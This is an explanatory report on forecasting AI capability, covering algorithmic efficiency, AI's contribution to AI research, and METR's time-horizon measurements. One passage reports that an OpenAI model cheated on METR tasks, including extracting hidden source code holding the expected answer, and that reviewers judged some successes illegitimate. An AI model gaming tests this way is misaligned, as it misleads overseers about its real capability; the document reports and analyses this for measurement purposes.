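Researchers can avoid this problem by running every idea and recording what happens. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks and tested them all. Five recent models then predicted the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. The squared correlation (R²) between its predicted changes and the actual ones was 0.49. Under a simple statistical model, the idea it ranked highest among many would yield about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

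Real research is probably harder to predict. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, to get enough bad outcomes. Such ideas may be easier to recognise than ones that were meant to help but failed. All five models also underestimated large changes, which matter most for a forecast of progress.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the results of earlier experiments in the same project. Some error is unavoidable because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. The best models had closed about half of the gap between this minimum and the error from assuming that nothing would change. Extrapolating the trend, Jaffe and Sherburn expect models to close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. But they also classified 540 of the solutions that AI models had submitted on their tasks, and found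 no truly new component in any of them. The results are therefore little evidence of whether anyone can predict the success of an idea as new as the transformer was in 2017.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected public logs of 682 training runs and asked models to predict the rest of each run from its settings and its first fifth. The best models predicted ordinary progress well, and showing them the logs of related runs cut their error by 39% when they were predicting training error. But even with failed runs in the record, no method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

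Training on such logs does seem to improve a model's predictions. A small model that Zhao and colleagues trained on public runs matched the best large model at predicting the training error, and *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that was trained on past experiments and predicts the results of new ones better than much larger models without that training. The leading AI companies probably have the fullest logs because they run the most experiments, and they have little reason to share those logs. Their forecasts of what will work could therefore become much better than anyone else's.

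An outside forecaster still has to rely mostly on published papers. These give a reasonable idea of which of two methods is better, and so of which existing methods are likely to spread over the next year or two. But they are a poor guide to how often new ideas succeed, because many failures are never published. A forecaster who needs that rate, for example to judge how soon something might replace today's dominant methods, should assume it is well below the success rate in the literature.

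## How much of AI progress comes from new ideas, and how much from computing power?

Even a reliable forecast of which research ideas will work would not be enough to predict how much more capable AI systems will become, because developers also improve their systems by training them with more compute. Compute and methods have advanced together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Research trends are more useful for forecasting capability if most of the progress came from new ideas.

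### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers combine it with the growth of compute in a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Efficiency is 1 for the methods of some base year, and rises to 3 when newer methods need only a third of the compute to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, doubling about every six months. If efficiency also grows 3-fold a year, then after two years a developer uses 16.8 times as much compute with methods that are 9 times as efficient, so effective compute, the product of the two, has grown 151-fold. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the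 old methods on 151 times the original compute.

Because the two factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms. In this example, compute accounts for 56% of the growth and efficiency for 44%. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year instead, compute's share would fall to 38%. So the split depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, which nobody has measured well.

### Estimates from past models

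Many forecasts rely on an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of English text. These tests measure how well a model predicts the next word. Ho and colleagues then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and training data, and allowed efficiency to improve over time. In simplified form:

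L = E + a / (N × e^(gt))^α + b / (D × e^(ht))^β

L is the error, N the number of adjustable weights, D the amount of training text and t the time in years. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data were, and a, b, α and β describe how the rest of the error shrinks as N and D grow. The rates g and h measure how quickly newer methods make each weight and each word more effective. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so overall efficiency grows by a factor of e^(g+h) a year.

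Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Their 95% range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress than better methods did. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the gains over the period as 22,000-fold in efficiency and seven orders of magnitude in compute, which gives compute about 62% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

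A simpler approach is to pick a level of performance, find the least compute that models needed to reach it at different dates, and fit a line. This assumes less about how compute affects performance, but few models reach any particular level, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

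*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so that more models can be compared on one scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits lines through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, reviews these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and adds a personal guess that includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

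| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ho and colleagues | Formula fitted to text prediction | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Formula fitted to many benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Lines through the most efficient models | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on all the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The range for the 2024 study is wider than the original one because it uses updated data.

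The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that the formulas all treat developers as having equally good methods at any one time, when companies with more compute may also have better researchers. Fitting the formulas to data can then overstate the gains from compute and understate those from methods, or the reverse. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

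A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that MIRI's high figure depends mainly on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily match them with much less compute. The figure may still be a fair estimate of how quickly others catch up with such a model, but it overstates how much more efficient the best methods become.

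*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the prices of open models and estimates that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, efficiency improves about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this figure beside the 2024 estimate and a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the price-based figure measures the cost of running a model, not of training it, so the agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

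All the estimates rest on public data, which rarely include the compute companies use for post-training. The estimates could also be too high if developers tuned their models to do well on benchmarks. A gain of several-fold a year seems likely, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is closer to threefold or tenfold.

### A few ideas that need a lot of compute

Standard estimates assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, removing one innovation at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most innovations improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and some made almost no difference. All the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, a type of network that many language models used before the transformer,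 whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target score and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023, though the top models used more. They got a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold, made up of three parts:

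- The switch to an early transformer recipe gave 352-fold.
- Dividing compute better between model size and training data gave 3.7-fold. Developers had been following a 2020 formula that called for too little data, until a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla corrected it.
- All the other innovations combined gave about 2.6-fold.

The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For someone training a tiny model with 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

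Part of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from growth in compute. Suppose a developer keeps using the same modern transformer but trains it with 4.1 times as much compute each year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year without any new invention, while its efficiency relative to a slightly older transformer stays the same. These figures imply that the advantage over LSTMs grows about 2.2-fold for every 10-fold increase in compute. If compute only doubled each year, for example because of a chip shortage, the measured gain would drop from 63% to about 27%, even if researchers had as many good ideas as before.

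The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million weights. Epoch AI notes that an earlier version extrapolated its results across five orders of magnitude of compute. That version reported a total gain of over 20,000-fold, at a somewhat larger scale, so the total is sensitive to the details. The finding that two innovations account for most of the gain is more robust, since it held under changes of up to 25% in the key difference between the two types of network. But the study stops in 2023 and leaves out models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI also notes that capability improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by ideas whose benefits depend on scale.

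### Better data

Better training data could explain some of the rest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that developers have gained more from improving their data than from changing their networks. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages, and now use heavily filtered text, along with material that other models generate for particular tasks.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of data and model improvements on the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Data improvements gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and model improvements gave a 3.7-fold gain.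 Using the newest of both gave about a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate effects would give a 44-fold gain, so the two kinds of improvement seem to overlap, even though Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent.

Experiments on such small models may overstate the value of clean data. Large models can absorb more low-quality text, and strict filtering may leave them with too little to train on. Patel and Han also think the main benefit of newer model designs was to make larger training runs possible, which their experiments could hardly measure.

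Efficiency can also appear to rise when developers train a small model on a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A forecaster who counted such gains in full would overestimate how quickly the best models improve.

### What a paper count can miss

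If two innovations produced most of the gain between 2012 and 2023, the number of papers is a poor predictor of progress. If such breakthroughs keep arriving at random, at an average rate of two every eleven years, the chance of none in the next five years is about 40%. Even if doubling the amount of research doubled that rate, the chance would still be 16%. A forecaster who correctly predicts how much research people will do could therefore still be badly wrong about its results.

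Waiting for a breakthrough to appear in the literature may not help forecasters much. An idea whose advantage grows with compute can look unremarkable in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that it might even do worse there. A university group might publish the idea without being able to show its value, and a company might confirm that value years later but never publish the result.

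The thousands of other papers still have value. Some methods save little compute but keep a large training run from breaking down, or finish the same calculations sooner. Experiments that count only operations don't measure these benefits. A breakthrough may also depend on many small improvements before anyone can use it at full scale. The number of papers is a bad predictor because it gives every contribution the same weight, regardless of its value.

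### Growing effort for steady progress

Economists have a model for the link between research effort and new ideas. In the version that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, here meaning efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, adding researchers increases discoveries less than proportionally, for example because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries provide useful tools, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas. When φ is below 1, constant effort produces slower and slower percentage growth, so effort must keep growing to hold the growth rate steady.

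Epoch AI uses a single number, the returns to research (r), to describe how efficiency responds to research effort. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Suppose r is 1 and research effort has tripled every year, so that efficiency has tripled every year too. If annual effort then stayed at its latest level, efficiency would rise 1.67-fold in the first year, 1.40-fold in the second and 1.29-fold in the third. The gains would shrink because each year's effort would add a smaller proportion to the cumulative total.

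Applying the model to publication counts gives an implausible result. The number of AI papers grew 8.8% a year, according to Stanford HAI. If that number tracked research effort and efficiency tripled each year, r would be about 13, and each doubling of research effort would have made AI more than 8,000 times as efficient. Papers at the five leading conferences grew 30% a year, which would still imply an 18-fold gain per doubling. Paper counts probably understate the growth of research at the leading companies, and growing compute probably produced part of the gain that the model attributes to research.

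The value of r matters most if AI systems take over the research. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces better software. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and nothing else gets in the way, but the feedback fades if r is below 1. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Most assume that efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and assuming 10-fold would roughly double r. But if much of the measured gain came from larger training runs, the true r is lower. Ho considers runaway progress less likely after weighing both points, but doesn't rule it out.

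### Are researchers or experiments scarcer?

If compute for experiments is scarce, extra researchers mostly wait for results. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale" but not at large scale. Researchers therefore need expensive large-scale tests to find out which ones work.

A single scarce input can limit the whole process, even when AI makes coding much faster. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before, overall speed rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s + s/k). When coding is half the work, making it 8 times as fast makes the whole process 1.78 times as fast, and even infinitely fast coding would only double its speed. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a similar argument to explain why producing much more code may bring little extra progress, though some colleagues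 disagree. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more of the company's code, the people who reviewed it became the bottleneck.

Researchers disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the rate of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of 5 times as fast and suggests that a model from the AI Futures Project would give about 8. It contrasts these with an estimate from Anthropic that implies roughly 40. If the rate of progress is proportional to a power of staff speed, a 10-fold speed-up would multiply the rate of progress by 2.7, 2.2 or 1.5 respectively. In all three estimates, research staff are only one of several inputs to progress.

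Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers might not remove the limits on AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an argument by Phil Trammell that millions of virtual researchers would have trouble dividing up their work and combining the results. At companies that can run thousands of AI agents, compute for experiments is probably scarcer than research labour, but it is uncertain how much this limits progress. Choosing experiments better could save much of that compute, and Claude seems to be improving at this. In Anthropic's tests, it matched human researchers' judgement about the next step in difficult research sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

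### How much does AI contribute to AI research?

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents AI's share of the work as one of three measures that companies could publish. The 26% estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, on a scale that Epoch AI developed.

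Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't show how much faster research has become. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if the tasks it leads never delayed the research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

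METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI help was making Anthropic's models improve faster. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal test results and data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI help alone sped up progress by a factor of around 1.7 to 1.8.

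The estimate is rough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Different analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate is still better evidence than a staff survey, which METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on in May, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

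By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on its latest model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research. It said that AI was automating some parts of the work but that people were still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of Google's production code. Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

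Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, steady progress requires growing effort, and AI may now provide much of that extra effort. AI would then be a major source of gains even though progress stays on its old trend. Google's use of AI may also have changed between the report and the interview, and a company's leaders have reason to sound enthusiastic about its products. The safety report is the stronger evidence because it refers to a measured index, but it describes an earlier period.

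METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't contradict Google's, because companies differ. Anthropic may use AI more effectively, or may have had more research tasks that AI could speed up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks lines of code, the number of experiments and the capability of its models separately. That seems sensible, since code and experiments can grow quickly while capability stays on trend.

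### Adjusting a projection

The readings lead to very different forecasts. The table shows how long it would take, under each reading, to make as much progress as five years would bring at the past rate.

| Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---:|
| No acceleration, as in Google's October report | 5 years |
| Twice the past rate for one year, then back to it | 4 years |
| 1.4 times the past rate throughout | 3.6 years |
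| Twice the past rate throughout | 2.5 years |
| Twice the past rate at first, with the rate doubling every year | 1.5 years |

The last row only illustrates compounding, and some forecasts are even faster. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But one company's recent record is a weak basis for extrapolating several years ahead, since compute or another input could become scarce once AI does most of the other work.

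Forecasters also need to avoid counting the same acceleration twice. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2023 than over the whole record, and AI help may already explain part of the difference. Doubling the faster trend to account for AI help would therefore probably overestimate progress. For the field as a whole, 1.4 times the earlier rate is a reasonable central assumption for the next year, though no acceleration and a doubling are both well within the plausible range. Google's next results will help narrow that range. If Kavukcuoglu is right and AI's help now outpaces the growing difficulty of research, the company's capability index should start to rise faster than its old trend, even after allowing for extra compute.

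## How are published test results turned into a projection of capability?

Forecasters build most projections of capability from published test results. They can fit a curve to one benchmark's scores, predict scores from planned compute, combine many benchmarks into an index, or extrapolate METR's time horizons. They can then adjust the projection for AI's help with research.

### One benchmark over time

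The simplest method is to take the best score on a benchmark at each date and fit a curve to those scores. A score can't pass 100%, so the curve has to be S-shaped. Forecasters convert each score p to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), fit a straight line to the results, and convert the line back into percentages. Suppose the best score rises from 30% to 50% in a year, which raises the log-odds by 0.85. At that rate, the best score would reach 70% after another year, 84% after two and 93% after three.

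This calculation assumes that a perfect score is possible, but some benchmark questions have wrong or ambiguous official answers. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contained an error. If errors limit the score in the example to 90%, the forecaster must divide each score by 0.9 before taking the log-odds. The projected record then reaches 85% after 2.8 years instead of 2.0, and never reaches 92%.

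The ceiling also affects how significant a small gain is. A rise from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the remaining errors, but if the ceiling is 90%, it removes half of the errors a system could still correct. Early scores barely constrain the ceiling, so it is better to estimate it by checking a sample of the questions than by fitting a curve. Multiple-choice tests also need a floor, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% for four options.

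Scores can rise without a gain in capability if test questions leak into the training data. Sarma and colleagues report documented cases across widely used benchmarks. A constant amount of leakage would raise scores but have little effect on the trend, while leakage that grows as a benchmark ages looks like progress. Benchmark makers can keep their questions private or replace them regularly, and some replace them every month. Forecasters then have to check that the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

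Saturation is a bigger problem for forecasts of more than a year or two. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A curve fitted to such a benchmark may predict correctly that scores will approach the maximum, but it can't show how much more capable systems will become after that.

### From compute to error, and from error to scores

Forecasters can also start from the amount of compute that developers plan to use. This takes two steps: a scaling law predicts the model's error at predicting text, and a second curve converts that error into a score on a task. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study that introduced Chinchilla, fitted this scaling law:

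L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

As before, L is the error, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text, in fragments. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, which gives an error of 1.94. With 100 times the compute, a developer could increase both N and D tenfold, and the predicted error would fall to 1.81. The predicted error cannot fall below 1.69, and these increases would halve the part above that limit.

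The constant of 1.69 is uncertain, as the ceiling of a benchmark is. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of the data from the study's charts and refitted the formula. They got a minimum error of 1.82, so in their version no amount of compute would bring the error down to 1.81.

Still, the first step can work well when a developer keeps the training method the same. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

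The second step is weaker because a small drop in error can have a large effect on a task score, or almost none. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% per step, 82%. Small models would score close to zero on a harder version of the task, so their scores would provide almost no information about where scores start to rise.

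Some developers have made the second step work. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI's report also mentions a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Meta used both steps for its Llama 3 models and extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the largest model's performance on a science exam.

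These successes involved one developer's own models, trained in similar ways. Two models with the same error can score very differently if one was trained on more computer code. Post-training can also greatly improve task scores without lowering the error at predicting text. Outsiders also lack N and D for many leading models, because the companies no longer disclose them. A scaling law therefore helps outsiders mostly to judge whether more compute should keep helping, and is a poor way for them to predict particular scores.

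### Many benchmarks on one scale

A forecaster who doesn't know how a company trained its models can compare their scores on many tests instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this for about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They applied principal component analysis to the models' scores on standard benchmarks. Because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others, a few weighted averages of the scores captured most of the differences between models. Within each family of models, these averages rose steadily with compute. The researchers then fitted S-curves relating the averages to performance on harder tasks, and used weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

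The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, uses a similar idea. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1 and an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, the hard benchmark is 2 points more difficult. A newer model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark is 2 points more capable than the old one, and a third model that scores 88% on it is 4 points more capable than the old one. The easy benchmark could hardly have separated the second and third models, because the formula gives them scores of 88% and 98% on it.

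Linking tests in this way reduces the problem of saturation, because new benchmarks can replace old ones as long as some models have been tested on both. But the index has no natural unit, so a forecaster who extrapolates it has to convert the result into something meaningful, such as a score on a particular test. That conversion has the same weakness as the step from error to task scores.

Selective reporting can also distort an index. Developers choose which results to publish, and the index will overrate a model if the table includes only its most favourable scores. Developers may also test their models differently, with some allowing more attempts per question or better tools. The best remedy for both problems is for one outside organisation to run the same tests on all the models in the same way.

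The projection also depends on the starting date of the data. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability, including its index, began rising faster around the time in 2024 when the first reasoning models appeared, which write out their reasoning before answering. A line fitted to data from 2022 onward would therefore underestimate recent growth, but projecting from 2024 onward means assuming that the faster pace will last. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, because developers can most easily train models on tasks where a program can verify the result.

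### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has a natural unit, which helps to explain why it has become so popular with forecasters. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It pays skilled contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
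2. It runs a model several times on each of 228 tasks and marks every attempt as a success or failure.
3. It fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. A larger β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer.
4. It draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its own data, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve to each sample. The spread of the results gives the 95% range.

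METR also calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model and release date | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon (95% range) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
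| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

How models rank depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that β is about 0.6, so its curve is shallow. It predicts success on 81% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 40% of attempts at 24-hour tasks.

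The ranges are also very wide. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the estimate for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At a doubling time of 131 days, that model's range spans about 15 months of progress.

### What can shift the estimate

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 suite that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the length of the rest. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Its estimates for the tasks that appear longest are likely too high, and correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

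METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Unlike the previous correction, taking these failures into account raises time horizons, by 28–47% according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

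The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved, and nearly doubled its 80% horizon. Some reasonable alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, and some raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

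*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* questions whether equal ratios of task length mean equal progress. It allows the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to curve, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have inflated the growth rate just after GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. It doesn't explain the later growth, because the record time horizon was already about 1 hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It reached 12 hours with Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 97 days.

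Leaked questions seem to be a smaller problem for METR than for most benchmarks because about 85% of its tasks are private. For most models, dropping the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40%, to just over 7 hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Most of the drop comes from a few research tasks that involve optimising a program. Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of work, so METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. But if a few tasks can change the result this much, the choice of tasks is a serious source of uncertainty whether or not any leaked.

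When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend became steeper because METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The new tasks were probably better on the whole, but nobody had defined in advance which population of tasks they should represent.

The test setup mattered less. METR changed its testing software at the same time and ran five models on the same tasks with both systems. With the new software, the time horizon of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These differences are small compared with the 95% ranges and don't all go in the same direction. Setups could matter more when a forecaster combines results from different organisations, which may give models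 different tools and budgets.

### When models outgrow or cheat the test

METR can locate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if the model fails enough long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so METR has little data to constrain the curve for a model that solves most of the suite.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an example from a different set of tasks, which an OpenAI model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The model scored close to the maximum on many of them, and its fitted time horizon was 150 minutes. When the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. The model's real answers had not changed, so most of the original figure was due to the lack of long tasks.

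Cheating also makes time horizons harder to estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

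METR normally counts cheating as failure, which seems the most sensible rule. The resulting estimate of capability is still too low if a model cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, and too high if reviewers miss some of the cheating. According to Metavert, reviewers in METR's May 2026 risk report judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

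Gaps in coverage can bias the trend too. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and after its May 2026 update it still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it publishes every estimate it is confident in once a model is public, so it probably isn't choosing results by how impressive they look. But the strongest models are the hardest to measure, and leaving them out would make progress appear slower than it is.

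### From a doubling time to a forecast

As of October 2026, METR's data implied that the time horizon had doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days. In November, METR published new results that added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That rate is consistent with the earlier measurements and would have taken the time horizon from 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 hours by August.

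To project a time horizon, a forecaster multiplies the starting value by 2^(t/d), where t is the time ahead and d is the doubling time. If a model's time horizon is one hour today and doubles every seven months, as in METR's record beginning in 2019, it will double 3.4 times in two years and reach about 11 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will double six times and reach 64 hours. After five years, the forecast would be about 380 hours (nine and a half work weeks) at the seven-month rate and 32,768 hours (roughly 16 years of full-time work) at the four-month rate.

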